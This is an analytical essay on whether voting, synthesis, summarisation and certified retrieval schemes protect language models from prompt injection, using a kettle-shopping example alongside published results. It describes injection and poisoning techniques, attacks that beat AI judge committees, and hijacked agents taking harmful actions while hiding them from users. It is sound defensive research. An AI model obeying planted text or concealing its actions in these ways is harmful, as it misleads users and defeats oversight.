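# Does combining the outputs of several language models remove prompt injections?

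## What prompt injection is, and what it would mean for aggregation to remove it

Prompt injection is an attack in which someone puts text into a language model's input that makes the model depart from the task its user or developer set. The term dates from 2022. Often the model reads the text in a web page, email, file or tool result during its ordinary work, so the attacker never has to take part in the conversation. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection.

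Many programs now let several models vote, have one model write a joint answer from several drafts, or pass a summary of what one model read to the next. Whether combining models in these ways removes planted text, as is commonly expected, depends on where the text enters and on what passes from one model to another.

### One input for instructions and data

A shopping assistant receives its developer's instructions, the shopper's question and the product pages as a single run of text. *Manipulating Large Language Models to Increase Product Visibility* (2024), an early experiment, used this arrangement with a list of coffee machines. The vendor controlled only its own product page, and a sequence of text on that page was enough to rank an expensive machine above cheaper ones. *SecInfer* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the attack using f for the model, s for the instruction the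 user intended, x for the data containing the planted text, and s‖x for the two joined end to end. The attack succeeds when f(s‖x) means the same as the answer the attacker wanted.

Developers can prevent a similar problem in databases, SQL injection, by using a "parameterised query", which guarantees that the database never runs a user's input as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C (2025) argues that language models have no equivalent, because inside the model there is "only ever 'next token'". He thinks developers may never be able to prevent prompt injection completely.

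Developers label the parts of a model's input, and the labels help. *Prompt Injection Through Forensic Evidence* (2026) cites a marking scheme called spotlighting that cut attack success from over 50% to below 2%, but warns that an attacker who knows a fixed scheme can imitate it. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) says that labels and delimiters do not form a hard security boundary, and Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) offer an explanation in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*. They trained small classifiers on a model's internal activations to detect which role (user, tool, the model's own reasoning) the model assigns to a piece of text. In a short conversation about gardening, style affected the scores more than labels did. Text in the style of the model's reasoning scored 85% as reasoning under the correct labels, 83% with no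 labels, and 85% when everything was labelled as the user's. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where the classifiers detected the least role confusion in the model to 70% where they detected the most.

*On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) claims to prove that perfect prevention of prompt injection is impossible in models that represent instructions and data in the same way and do not enforce a separation between them. Even if the proof is correct, it does not establish how often attacks succeed, and combining several models might lower that rate.

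### Injected instructions and poisoned content

Suppose a shopper asks which electric kettle to buy, and several models read pages about the kettles on sale. The maker of kettle K has added a sentence to its product page asking AI assistants to name K as the best choice. That sentence is an injected instruction. If the maker replaces it with a claim that K won a laboratory test that never took place, the page contains poisoned content instead of an injected instruction. Poisoned content is false or slanted material meant to change the answer. A model that believes the test result is still doing the shopper's task, but with bad information.

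Companies already try the first of these. Microsoft (2026) described firms that plant requests for favourable treatment in links that pre-fill an assistant's prompt, and called this "AI Recommendation Poisoning". The aim is the same as in the kettle example, but the request arrives through a link instead of a page. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) considers a case closer to the kettle example, in which someone plants a review to raise a product's ranking.

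The distinction between instructions and false claims matters because most defences look for instructions. DataSentinel, a detector discussed in *Prompt Injection Through Forensic Evidence*, gives a model a test instruction and flags any input that makes the model abandon it. A false claim contains no competing instruction, so the detector doesn't flag it. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) notes that an agent can follow no outside instructions and still act on bad data, for instance by copying it into a tool's settings.

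Paeng (2026) compared the two kinds of text in *The Injection Paradox*. He altered one of 40 documents about wireless earbuds from nine brands, gave the full set to models, and counted how often the target product reached the top two recommendations.

| Model | Document unaltered | Slanted claims, no instruction | Instruction added |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 17% | 24% | 40% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 14% | 37% | 12% |
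| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 26% | 70% | 8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 54% | 66% | 8% |

With 50 or 100 trials per cell, chance could explain the rise from slanted claims in GPT-4o-mini and Opus, but it is unlikely to explain the rise in Haiku or Sonnet. The instruction helped the product with one model and badly hurt it with two. An aggregator that removed every command would not change the middle column. Poisoned content also fails sometimes. The forensic-evidence paper cites a test in which planted comments claiming that someone had already audited the code did not significantly change the verdicts of eight code-review models.

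### Three ways of combining outputs

An aggregator is the rule or model that turns several outputs into one. The three arrangements differ in what text reaches the last step:

```
Voting:         pages → several models → one short answer each → count → winner
Synthesis:      pages → several models → one draft each → writing model → new answer
Summarisation:  pages → reading model → summary → next model → answer
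```

In voting, a fixed rule counts discrete answers and no model rewrites them. If N models return the answers a₁ to a_N, the rule picks the answer a that the most models returned. *The Consensus Trap* (2026), a study of groups in which most members are corrupted, points out that this is strictly plurality voting, since the winner can have less than half the votes. The letter K is the only thing from kettle K's page that can reach the count.

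Synthesis replaces the count with a model that reads all the drafts and writes one new answer. A draft can carry whole sentences from the product page into the writing model's input, and that model has the same weakness as the models before it. In summarisation, a model condenses what it has read and passes the summary to the next model in place of the original. Later models never see what the summary leaves out, which can include any sign of who wrote what.

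Real designs don't always fit one of these categories. *Mind the Web* (2025), which examines assistants that operate a web browser, proposes sending the same task to several models and acting only when a majority of them propose similar actions. This resembles voting, but a language model compares the actions, so text from the other models reaches the combining step.

### Where the attacker stands

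The attacker can place instructions in a source that every model reads, place them in a source that only one model reads, or control one model's output.

Suppose five models each read their own set of reviews comparing the same kettles, then choose one by plain vote. Only one set includes kettle K's page, which contains an injected instruction. The model that reads it names K, the other four name kettle L, and L wins. If all five sets include K's page, no unexposed models remain to outvote the exposed ones. The instruction that swayed one model can now sway the rest, and K may win five to nothing under the same counting rule. K could still lose, since Paeng's figures show one instruction pushing different models in opposite directions.

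Even in the favourable case, the unexposed models have to agree with one another to outvote the injection. If three of them name three different kettles and the fourth picks K on its merits, K wins with two votes, one of them from the exposed model.

An attacker who controls a model's output does not need to put instructions on the product page. *The Consensus Trap* gives the example of a travel assistant that consults five commercial services, three of which have private instructions from their providers to recommend a sponsored hotel. The other two detect that the hotel has too few rooms but are outvoted. If K's maker runs only one of five shopping services, voting limits it to one vote. It has much more influence if a model combines the services' drafts into a single answer, because its service can return a long draft that includes a request to that model.

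An attack can also move from one position to another. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) describes a compliance-checking agent that reads a tool result containing planted text and sends an approval to the coordinating model, which accepts it without checking again. The attacker started with a source that one model read, but from the coordinator's side now controls that model's output. Paul and Nandy therefore count attacks through tool results separately from attacks through messages between agents. On their six-agent test system, 43% of the attacks through tool results succeeded.

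### Four outcomes for planted text

After the outputs have passed through an aggregator, the sentence on kettle K's page can have met one of four ends:

1. It is gone, and the shopper gets the recommendation that a clean page would have produced.
2. The answer repeats it as a source's claim: K's own page asks AI assistants to recommend K.
3. The answer repeats it as fact ("K is the best choice"), or passes it on as an instruction to the next model.
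4. The wording contains no trace of it, yet it has changed the answer. K has moved up the list, or a rival has dropped out.

Here, aggregation counts as sanitising an injection only if it removes the injected sentence or repeats it as a claim attributed to its source. Attribution is enough because the shopper, or the next model, can see whose interest the sentence serves and discount it. A bare vote cannot include an attribution because its output is only a letter.

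Many experiments report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that reach the attacker's goal as the study defines it. Researchers who measure success by searching the output for the attacker's words miss every case in which the injected text changed the answer without appearing in it. In *Poisoning the Watchtower*, Pandey and Bhujang (2026) had GPT-4o-mini summarise synthetic security logs, which are records of network traffic that include fields written by an intruder. They planted text that imitated the layout of a finished analysis. With no defence in place, 96% of the summaries of malicious entries left out the attack, played it down or concluded that all was well. By their count, none of these summaries contained the label "benign", so a monitor that checks for the label would have missed nearly all of them. However, the one output they print does describe the entry as benign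 in its prose. The 96% therefore includes both summaries that repeated the attacker's words and summaries that were changed without repeating them, and Pandey and Bhujang don't report the two separately.

Paeng's results show another way that scoring can miss an injection's effect. When the altered earbud document contained the instruction along with slanted claims and padding, Opus never placed the product in its top two in 50 trials. With that document removed from the collection, it did so in 28% of trials. The planted text had made Opus discount three unaltered documents about the same brand, and Opus gave no refusal that might have alerted a reader. Anyone scoring only whether the product was promoted would record a perfect defence, even though the text changed the answer. A competitor could plant such text to hurt the product's ranking. Detecting this requires running the model on the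 clean page as well and comparing the two sets of answers.

### The case for aggregation

The argument that combining models should remove an injection has credible support. *The Consensus Trap* acknowledges that the argument is appealing, because one model's mistake need not become the system's decision, and then describes how voting fails. It also cites a result from voting theory that when voters err independently in certain specified ways, several common voting rules select the answer most likely to be correct. *Mind the Web* expects a majority requirement to stop an injection that works on only one model. Anthropic's security documentation for Claude Code, its programming assistant, lists web page summaries among the safeguards against prompt injection. For most pages, a separate model call reads the page, and the main model receives only that call's answer.

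The argument that combining models' outputs removes prompt injections assumes four things. First, the attack reaches few of the models. Second, the models fail independently, so what misleads one does not mislead the others. Third, the combining step is immune to injection. Fourth, rewriting a page's content removes any commands in it.

Voting relies on the first two. Liu and colleagues object that methods which sample many answers and count them assume errors that are "independent and benign", whereas an injection pushes all the answers the same way. Majority voting depends on that assumption. *Mind the Web* acknowledges this problem, warning that models may share vulnerabilities. It is easy to accept that the combining step is immune if it only counts names, but much harder if it is a model that reads drafts.

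Summarisation depends mostly on the premise about rewriting, and the early evidence on that premise conflicts. Ye and colleagues tested planted text that imitated a model's own reasoning, then had another model rephrase it to keep the argument but remove the characteristic style. Attack success fell from 61% to 10%. But Pandey and Bhujang found summarising the most vulnerable of their three tasks. The planted text that altered 96% of summaries flipped only 17% of verdicts when the model had to classify each entry. Part of that difference comes from scoring, since a summary could fail in milder ways than a verdict could. The two experiments also used different set-ups. The rephrasing model in the first was instructed to strip a style from the text, whereas a summariser has to select which parts of a page matter, and the planted text can influence that selection before any rewriting begins.

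## Voting among models that all read the same poisoned text

Even when every model reads kettle K's page, voting can help if only some of them follow the injection. Whether it helps depends on how often each model follows the injection and whether the models tend to do so in the same cases.

### Condorcet's theorem and five voters

The mathematical argument for voting goes back to the jury theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. The theorem assumes that an odd number of voters choose between a right answer and a wrong one, that each is right with the same probability, and that one voter's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. If that probability is above one half, a majority is right more often than a single voter, and its chance of being right approaches 100% as the group grows. If the probability is below one half, the majority is right less often than a single voter,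 and adding voters lowers its chance further.

Suppose five models read K's page and choose between K and kettle L, which is the better product. The injection hijacks a model when it turns that model's vote to K. If it hijacks each model with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least three of the five vote for K is:

```
10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵
```

When p is 30%, this is about 16%, so voting roughly halves the attacker's success rate. When p is 60%, it is about 68%, so the shopper would be safer asking one model.

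Now suppose the failures overlap because one injection in five is strong enough to hijack every model, while the rest hijack each model independently 12.5% of the time. Each model is still hijacked 30% of the time on average (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125 = 0.3), so testing the models one at a time would show no difference from the independent case. But a majority is now hijacked about 21% of the time instead of 16%, and all five are hijacked together about 20% of the time instead of 0.24%.

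Adding voters doesn't help much either when the models' failures overlap. With 25 independent models that are each hijacked 30% of the time, the injection wins a majority in fewer than 2% of cases. With the overlap, it still wins a majority in 20% of cases, because the strong injections hijack every model, however many there are.

When the models' failures overlap, about 94% of the majorities for K are unanimous, compared with about 1.5% when the failures are independent. A shopper who takes a five-to-nothing vote as a sign of safety is therefore reassured by the most effective injections.

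Researchers can look for overlap by measuring the transfer rate, which is the share of injections hijacking one model that also hijack another. This rate is 30% in the independent case, the same as for injections in general, and 71% in the overlapping case. A transfer rate therefore means little unless it is compared with the rate at which injections in general hijack the second model.

### How often models fail together

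Korgul, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested the same prompt injections on web agents using six different models in *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents*. They ran the agents on existing copies of six websites, including Gmail and Amazon, and put the injections in fields that ordinary users can edit, such as a calendar event's address. An injection succeeded if the agent clicked its button or link. They tested each model on all 630 combinations of 18 tasks and 35 injection templates. The injections succeeded in 13% of combinations against GPT-5 and 43% against DeepSeek-R1.

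These failures overlapped heavily. Claude Sonnet 3.7 was vulnerable to 20% of all the injections, but to 90% of those that had worked on GPT-5. Injections that had worked on GPT-5 also worked on the other five models 82.5% of the time on average. Injections that had worked on DeepSeek-R1 worked on the other five only 39.1% of the time, which Korgul and colleagues describe as poor transfer, but that is still nearly double the success rate of about 21% for the whole set on those five models.

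Some of the overlap comes from the pages rather than from similarity between the models. Buttons, for instance, worked more than three times as often as links. This makes no difference to a vote, since all the models see the same button.

Korgul and colleagues conclude that the injections that beat the strongest model are roughly a subset of those that beat the weaker ones, which makes voting less effective. Excluding Llama 4 Maverick, which completed only 22% of its tasks even without an attack, their models fell to 13%, 20%, 27%, 30% and 43% of injections. If these five models failed independently, a majority would fall to about 11% of injections. If the injections were perfectly nested, so that whatever beat one model also beat every weaker one, a majority would fall whenever the middle model did, which is 27% of the time. The real figure is presumably between the two. GPT-5 alone fell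 to 13%, so adding the four weaker models would at best have helped slightly and could have doubled the risk.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition that produced a much larger set of attacks. Its 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. To succeed, an attack had to make the agent take a specified harmful action, and in nearly every scenario the agent's reply to the user also had to show no sign of that action. Success rates ranged from 0.5% of attempts on Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

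Dziemian and colleagues then reran 2,679 of the successful attacks on all the models. The 44 attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 worked on each of the other models between 44% and 81% of the time. But of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL 235B, one of the weakest models, 0% worked on Opus 4.5 and 1% on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

The range of 44% to 81% rests on few attacks, so each figure could easily be off by ten points or more. Attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded in only 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards its score, so some of the overlap may reflect scenarios in which any agent is easy to fool. Participants could also adapt an attack that had worked on one model for use on another, which Dziemian and colleagues say may have inflated transfer. Many attacks failed when rerun on a model they had previously fooled, so some of the apparent disagreement between models is due to chance.

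I still expect a real attacker to benefit from the same overlap, because one person can write text that works across many scenarios and models. Dziemian and colleagues found 63 nearly identical attacks from one participant that presented the agent's situation as a simulation with its own control panel. These attacks succeeded in 21 of the 41 scenarios and against nine models.

Newer models may resist more of these attacks. Of the rerun attacks, 16% succeeded against Gemini 3 Pro, which was not in the competition, compared with 45% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Greater resistance lowers p for each voter, which helps any vote, but it doesn't make the remaining failures independent.

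The two studies suggest that the value of voting depends on the attacker. A group of mostly robust models will reject text developed against a weak model, but it offers much less protection against text that already works on its strongest model.

### Repeated samples from one model

A cheaper form of voting asks one model the same question several times and takes the most frequent answer. This method, called self-consistency, was designed to improve accuracy on reasoning problems. The answers differ because the program picks each token at random, according to probabilities the model assigns.

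Planted text changes those probabilities for every sample. The samples are drawn independently, but each has the same chance of being hijacked. If an injection hijacks 90% of samples, it wins a majority of five 99% of the time. If it hijacks 10%, it wins less than 1% of the time. Voting over samples therefore makes an injection less likely to succeed if it hijacks fewer than half of samples, and more likely if it hijacks more than half.

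Liu and colleagues tested self-consistency on Llama 3.1 8B against an attack that combines several known techniques. Across six kinds of task, self-consistency reduced the attack's success rate from 54–87% without a defence to 34–45%.

The vote may have contributed little to that drop. Prompting the model to reason step by step, without a vote, reduced attack success to between 17% and 37%, which was lower than with self-consistency on five of the six tasks. However, the reasoning prompt badly reduced accuracy on two sets of exam questions, even without an attack. Self-consistency also left many answers wrong. On a task that sorts news articles by topic, its accuracy was 81% on clean articles and 22% on attacked ones.

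SecInfer, the defence that Liu and colleagues propose, keeps the repeated samples but changes how it produces them and how it chooses among them:

1. For each of five samples, the program picks at random from a set of system prompts. One asks the model to break the question down, another to interpret it in a slightly unusual way. All of them tell the model to finish by answering the question asked at the very beginning.
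2. If the task has a fixed list of valid answers, the program discards every response that isn't on the list, then takes the most frequent of those left.
3. If the task allows free text, the program groups responses with similar meanings and takes one representative from each group. A judge model sees the user's instruction and the representatives, and selects the one that best fits the instruction. It can also reject them all.

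In the free-text version, the program ignores the size of each group, so one good response can beat four hijacked ones. Liu and colleagues show a case where this happened. In the fixed-list version, the program counts votes but often discards hijacked responses first. For example, if the user asked for a news topic and the injection made the model check for spam, the program discards the answer because it isn't a topic.

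SecInfer held attack success to 2% or less across seven existing attacks. Liu and colleagues also designed six attacks specifically against it, including some aimed at the judge model, and none succeeded more than 6% of the time. But an attacker who knew the system prompts could still reduce correct answers to between 1% and 12%, depending on the task, even without getting the system to give the attacker's chosen answer.

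SecInfer has a more serious weakness when the attacker wants an answer that would be valid for the user's task. Liu and colleagues tested this with reviews that the model had to label positive or negative, where the attacker wanted the opposite label. The attack succeeded 90% of the time without SecInfer and 79% with it. The same weakness applies to the kettle case, because the shopper asked for a kettle and K is a kettle, so a response that names K passes the filter and fits the instruction. SecInfer is good at detecting when a model has switched to a different task, but the maker of K doesn't need the model to switch.

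### Committees of AI judges

The most encouraging figures for voting come from Maloyan and Namiot (2025), in *Adversarial Attacks on LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*. They studied models that act as judges, scoring a text or choosing the better of two. An attack succeeded if it moved a score by at least two points or reversed a choice. They tried four attacks:

- a plain command to give a high score;
- the same kind of command after a string of long, rare words;
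- a command placed after relevant-sounding context and a fake official notice;
- text produced by an automated search, which repeatedly recombined and altered candidate attacks and kept those that moved the judge most.

They then tested committees in which the majority decided a choice and the median decided a score.

| Attack | Single judges | Five mixed models | Seven mixed models |
|---|---|---|---|
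| Plain command | 30–67% | 19% | 12% |
| Rare words, then command | 25–56% | 15% | 10% |
| Context and notice, then command | 39–68% | 23% | 16% |
| Automated search | 43–74% | 27% | 19% |

Maloyan and Namiot also report that committees of models with different architectures resisted attacks significantly better than committees with a single architecture, which fits the idea that similar models share weaknesses. They recommend committees of five to seven varied models for important decisions.

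The reported 27% success rate against a committee is hard to reconcile with the single-judge figures, however. In the main experiment, the automated search beat the five judges 72%, 74%, 58%, 46% and 43% of the time. If those five formed a committee and failed independently at those rates, a majority would be fooled in about 66% of cases. Whatever the overlap in their failures, the rate could not be much below 31%, because the five would cast an average of 2.9 hijacked votes per case and a majority needs only three.

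The committees' apparent resistance has several possible explanations. They may have included models other than those five judges. The main text lists five models, but an appendix gives settings for seven, adding Mistral-7B and Phi-3.5-mini, which would account for the committee of seven. The single-judge results don't include those two, so readers can't check how vulnerable they were. The voting rule may also have helped. Committees needed 60% agreement, which for seven members means five votes instead of the four needed for a simple majority, and Maloyan and Namiot don't report how often a committee fell short. If they counted those cases as failed attacks, some of the apparent resistance came from committees that reached no verdict.

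The most important possibility is that the attacks weren't designed to fool a committee, since none of the four is described as having been developed against one. Maloyan's doctoral thesis, *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026), describes the search procedure in more detail. It targets a single model and queries it up to 1,000 times. Text tuned to one judge naturally does worse against six others. An attacker who could query the whole committee could run the same search and keep whatever changed the committee's verdict, though this would take several times as many queries. Liu and colleagues built a similar attack against SecInfer, optimising one piece of text to work under several system prompts at once. So the 10% to 19% range applies to attackers who don't know that they face a committee or lack the resources to test against it.

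The thesis reuses the 2025 committee results for the automated search, with credit to the earlier paper, so it doesn't provide independent confirmation. It adds a figure of 39% for a committee of three and widens the margins of error. For seven models, it gives 19.3% plus or minus 5.5 points, where the earlier paper gave a margin of 2.5. The wider margin for five models just reaches the 31% minimum, so sampling error could explain that mismatch, but not the distance from 66%.

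Maloyan is cautious about using Condorcet's theorem to explain the committees' success. He estimates each judge's accuracy as the share of attacks it withstands, which gives 26% for Gemma-3-4B and 42% for Llama-3.2-3B. Both are below the one half that the theorem requires, and only the two proprietary judges, GPT-4 and Claude-3-Opus, are above it. He hypothesizes that the committees succeed because differences between the judges' architectures keep them from failing together.

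His headline comparison is also generous. He reports that committees reduce attack success by 47 to 55 percentage points, but he measures this against Gemma-3-4B, the weakest judge. Compared with Claude-3-Opus, the strongest, the reduction is 16 to 24 points, which would still be useful if it held up against an attacker who targeted the committee.

### Voting on an agent's actions

The developer of an agent that can send emails, delete files or make payments could require several models to approve each action first. *Mind the Web* proposes that a majority must approve. Requiring a larger majority or unanimity would make a harmful action harder to approve, but it would also make a legitimate one easier to block.

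The models have to vote on their actions rather than on what they tell the user. In one of the competition's scenarios, an injected email made the agent mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of an otherwise ordinary summary. Five hijacked agents could each produce a summary like this, and a program comparing the summaries would find that they agreed.

The table applies the earlier example to three approval rules. Each model is hijacked 30% of the time, either independently or with one injection in five hijacking all of them. A hijacked model votes for the harmful action in the middle columns and against the legitimate action in the last two. The other models always vote correctly.

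| Votes needed | Harmful action passes, independent | Harmful action passes, overlapping | Legitimate action blocked, independent | Legitimate action blocked, overlapping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 16% | 21% | 16% | 21% |
| 4 of 5 | 3% | 20% | 47% | 30% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.2% | 20% | 83% | 59% |

Requiring a unanimous vote nearly eliminates harmful actions if the models fail independently. When their failures overlap, moving from three votes to five lowers the risk by about one percentage point, while legitimate actions fail almost three times as often. Classical rules for groups with compromised members assume a limit on the number compromised, but an injection on a page that all the models read can compromise more of them than any such limit allows.

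Blocking is also easier for the attacker, because under unanimity only one model has to refuse, stall or propose something different. In Korgul and colleagues' tests, agents ran out of steps in 639 of 3,780 runs after meeting the injected text, although some of the weaker agents might have got stuck anyway. Maloyan and Namiot took their rare-words attack from a Kaggle competition whose aim was to write essays that made AI judges disagree, and many entrants succeeded.

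Disagreement among the models can serve as a warning. Maloyan's committee procedure flags a case for human review when too few members agree. For a large payment, it seems sensible to require unanimity and send every split vote to a person, because a delay does little harm compared with a theft. For an agent that takes hundreds of small steps in a task, the same rule could leave the user approving most of them by hand. The rule would also catch few of the harmful majorities in the overlapping example, because nearly all of them are unanimous.

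Here too, SecInfer uses a judge model instead of counting votes. The model proposes five candidate actions, and the judge picks the one that best serves the user's request. On InjecAgent, a set of test cases for agents that use tools, this cut attack success from between 37% and 68% to 2% or less. On AgentDojo, a similar test set, it cut attack success from 21% to 2% and barely changed how many tasks the agent completed. The competition's harmful actions would probably be harder to reject, because its designers chose actions close to the user's task. For example, marking an email as read is normal for an email assistant, so a judge that checks only whether an action fits the request is unlikely to reject it.

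## Separating the sources before combining the answers

When several models read the same page, one strong injection can change all their answers. A developer can prevent this by having each model read different pages. Xiang, Wu and colleagues call this approach isolate-then-aggregate in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (2024). They designed it for retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a program fetches passages from the web or a document collection and a model uses them to answer a question.

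An ordinary RAG program joins all the retrieved passages into one input, so an instruction planted in one passage can affect everything the model writes. RobustRAG, built by Xiang and colleagues, divides the passages into groups that don't overlap and gets a separate answer from each group. It then combines the answers by a rule that limits how much any one answer can contribute. A planted passage belongs to only one group, so it can corrupt only one answer.

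Separating the sources restores the premise that the attack reaches few of the models. Shared weaknesses also matter much less, because a call that never sees the injection can't follow it. All the answers can therefore come from the same model. The developer only has to assume that the attacker controls few of the passages.

### Ten pages with one vote each

Suppose a program fetches ten pages about kettles and asks a model to choose a kettle from each page alone. Seven answers are kettle L, one is kettle K, and two are "not enough information", so L leads K by six votes.

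If an attacker replaces a page that favoured L with one that favours K, then L loses a vote and K gains one, so the lead shrinks by two:

```
Pages replaced     0      1      2      3
Votes, L to K     7–1    6–2    5–3    4–4
```

An attacker who replaces two pages can't change the winner, whatever those pages contain, but replacing three can force a tie. Replacing a page that yielded no vote cuts the lead by only one, and rewriting the page that already yielded a vote for K doesn't help the attacker.

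We can also use the same arithmetic to infer the original pages' choice from the observed votes. If L is six votes ahead and the attacker controls at most two of the pages, the original pages would also have chosen L, although that answer could still be wrong. The argument also assumes that the model gives the same answer to the same page, so Xiang and colleagues have it always take the most probable token instead of picking one at random.

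Many attacks add new pages instead of replacing old ones. The new pages push the lowest-ranked ones out of the top ten, and the attacker can't choose which pages those are. If three new pages favouring K push out the two that abstained and one that favoured L, L still wins by six votes to four. L wins whenever its lead among the remaining original pages is larger than the number of new pages. On multiple-choice questions about recent news, Xiang and colleagues could guarantee correct answers to 71% of questions when an attacker added one passage, but to only 59% when the attacker replaced one.

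### Combining answers in free text

Votes are harder to count when the model can word its answers freely. "Mount Everest" and "Everest is the highest" are the same answer, but a program that simply compares text would count them as two. RobustRAG has two algorithms for this problem. One of them counts keywords:

1. The model answers the question from each group of passages separately, or says that it doesn't know.
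2. A program extracts the informative words and phrases from each answer, such as names and numbers. It counts each of them once per answer, so an attacker gains nothing by repeating a word.
3. The program discards words that appear in too few answers.
4. The model receives the question and the remaining words in alphabetical order, without the passages, and writes the final answer.

For short answers, a word is kept only if it appears in at least min(0.2n, 3) answers, where n is the number of groups that produced an answer. With ten answers the minimum is two, so two planted pages can add a new word but one can't. If five or fewer groups produce an answer, a word from a single page is kept.

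The model that writes the final answer receives only the words that passed the filter, so an attacker who controls only one page has little chance of getting an instruction to it.

The other algorithm, decoding aggregation, combines the model's predictions while it is writing:

1. The program sets aside any group from which the model would very probably answer "I don't know".
2. For each remaining group, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token.
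3. The program adds up each token's probabilities across the groups.
4. If the leading token is ahead of the second by more than a set margin, the program adds it to the answer. Otherwise it adds the token that the model would choose without any passages.
5. The program repeats the last three steps until the answer is complete.

A probability can't exceed one, so each planted passage can add at most one to a token's total. If the clean passages give "L" a total of 6.2 and "K" a total of 1.1, one planted passage can't put "K" ahead. Falling back on the model's own prediction helps mainly with long answers, where the surrounding sentence determines many of the words. The method needs the model's token probabilities, and Xiang and colleagues didn't run it on GPT-3.5 because it would have taken too many calls.

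### What the certificate guarantees

Defences often fail against attacks designed specifically for them. Xiang and colleagues therefore compute a certificate, which is the minimum score guaranteed on a given question under any attack that plants a given number of passages. They assume that the attacker knows the question, the model and every detail of the defence.

For keyword aggregation, the calculation starts from the answers that the clean passages produce. Some words appear in these answers often enough that the attacker can't remove them, and others appear too rarely for the planted passages to add them. The attacker can only affect whether the words in between are included. The procedure runs the final step with every combination of those words and takes the worst result. If there are more than about 15 such words, it stops and counts the question as having no guarantee.

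The table gives results for Llama 2 7B with ten passages, each in its own group. The attacked column shows the results when one passage contained an injected instruction. The biography figures are scores out of 100 from a judge model, and the others are percentages of correct answers.

| Task | Method | Clean | Attacked | Guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recent news | No defence | 61 | 1 | 0 |
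| Recent news | Keywords | 64 | 64 | 34 |
| Recent news | Decoding | 61 | 59 | 31 |
| Natural Questions | No defence | 57 | 2 | 0 |
| Natural Questions | Keywords | 56 | 55 | 31 |
| Natural Questions | Decoding | 53 | 51 | 36 |
| Biographies | No defence | 72 | 18 | 0 |
| Biographies | Keywords | 62 | 59 | 46 |
| Biographies | Decoding | 71 | 68 | 39 (estimate) |

A guarantee of 34% means that 34% of the answers stay correct whatever the attacker writes in one added passage. Accuracy against the best possible attack lies between the guaranteed figure and the accuracy measured under the tested attacks.

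Across the short-answer tests with Llama 2 and Mistral 7B, RobustRAG cut the success rate of injected instructions from 66–97% to 5–15%, and that of false claims without instructions from 37–80% to 3–15%. It works against both because it limits how much each passage can contribute to the answer, however the passage misleads the model.

These tests used at most 100 questions per task and models from 2024 or earlier. *RAGSentinel* (Quan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) retested the keyword approach on Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, with one poisoned passage in ten. Attacks succeeded on 6–18% of questions from the Natural Questions dataset, close to the original result, but these models are also small.

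The certificate measures a system's robustness on a test set. Calculating it requires passages known to be clean and a correct answer to score against. A shopper has neither, so they can't use the certificate to tell whether the answer on their screen is protected.

### Selecting passages that agree

Other certified methods try to remove planted passages before a model writes the final answer. Tan, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *PRA-RAG*, do this with embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent texts so that similar texts have similar numbers. Their program fetches eight passages and then takes these steps:

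1. It forms every possible set of three passages, which gives 56 sets.
2. It joins the three embeddings in each set into one long vector.
3. For each set, it finds the smallest angle within which more than half of all the sets lie. It selects the set for which this angle is smallest.
4. It averages the three embeddings in the selected set, giving more weight to passages that are closer to the question, and passes this average to the model instead of the text. For GPT models, it first uses Llama 3 8B to turn the average back into text.

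If one passage is poisoned, 35 of the 56 sets are clean, which is a majority. If two are poisoned, only 20 sets are clean and the proof no longer applies. Tan and colleagues describe their main setting as 20% poisoned, but 20% of eight passages is 1.6, which they round down to one.

In that setting, four kinds of attack succeeded between 0% and 9% of the time across six models and three sets of questions, and accuracy ranged from 30% to 75%. On Mistral 7B, attacks succeeded 1–3% of the time against PRA-RAG and 9–24% against RobustRAG. However, RobustRAG answered more questions correctly under attack. On HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several passages, RobustRAG answered 56% correctly and PRA-RAG answered 37%. On Vicuna 7B, PRA-RAG did better on both measures.

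PRA-RAG's proof limits how far poisoned passages can move the selected embedding, but it doesn't establish that the model's answer will be correct. The average limits in the main tests ranged from 0.84 to 2.34 radians, or about 48 to 134 degrees. Vectors 90 degrees apart have a cosine similarity of zero, so the largest limits rule out very little.

The guarantee of selecting a clean set also requires a gap between the embeddings of clean and poisoned sets. Tan and colleagues say in their main text that they don't assume strict separation, but in an appendix they assume a gap and acknowledge that the guarantee fails without one. A page that copied an honest kettle review and changed only the winner might leave little gap.

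Another of their tests suggests that this gap matters more than having a majority of clean sets. With four poisoned passages in 20, fewer than half of the sets are clean, yet attacks succeeded at most 3% of the time. The poisoned passages were probably easy to distinguish from the rest, as a plot of the embeddings in the paper also suggests. Tan and colleagues designed the method mainly to counter false content rather than injected instructions.

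*ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) also tested injected instructions. In this system, a model answers from each page alone, and a second model checks every pair of answers for contradictions. The system then finds the largest set of pages whose answers don't contradict one another, favouring higher-ranked pages in a tie. The first model then answers again from the full text of those pages.

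For long answers, this works much better than RobustRAG's keywords because the model that writes the final answer doesn't have to reconstruct a biography from isolated phrases. With GPT-4o-mini, biographies scored 80 on clean pages and 78–79 when one of ten pages contained an injected instruction. RobustRAG scored 60–61 with or without the injection.

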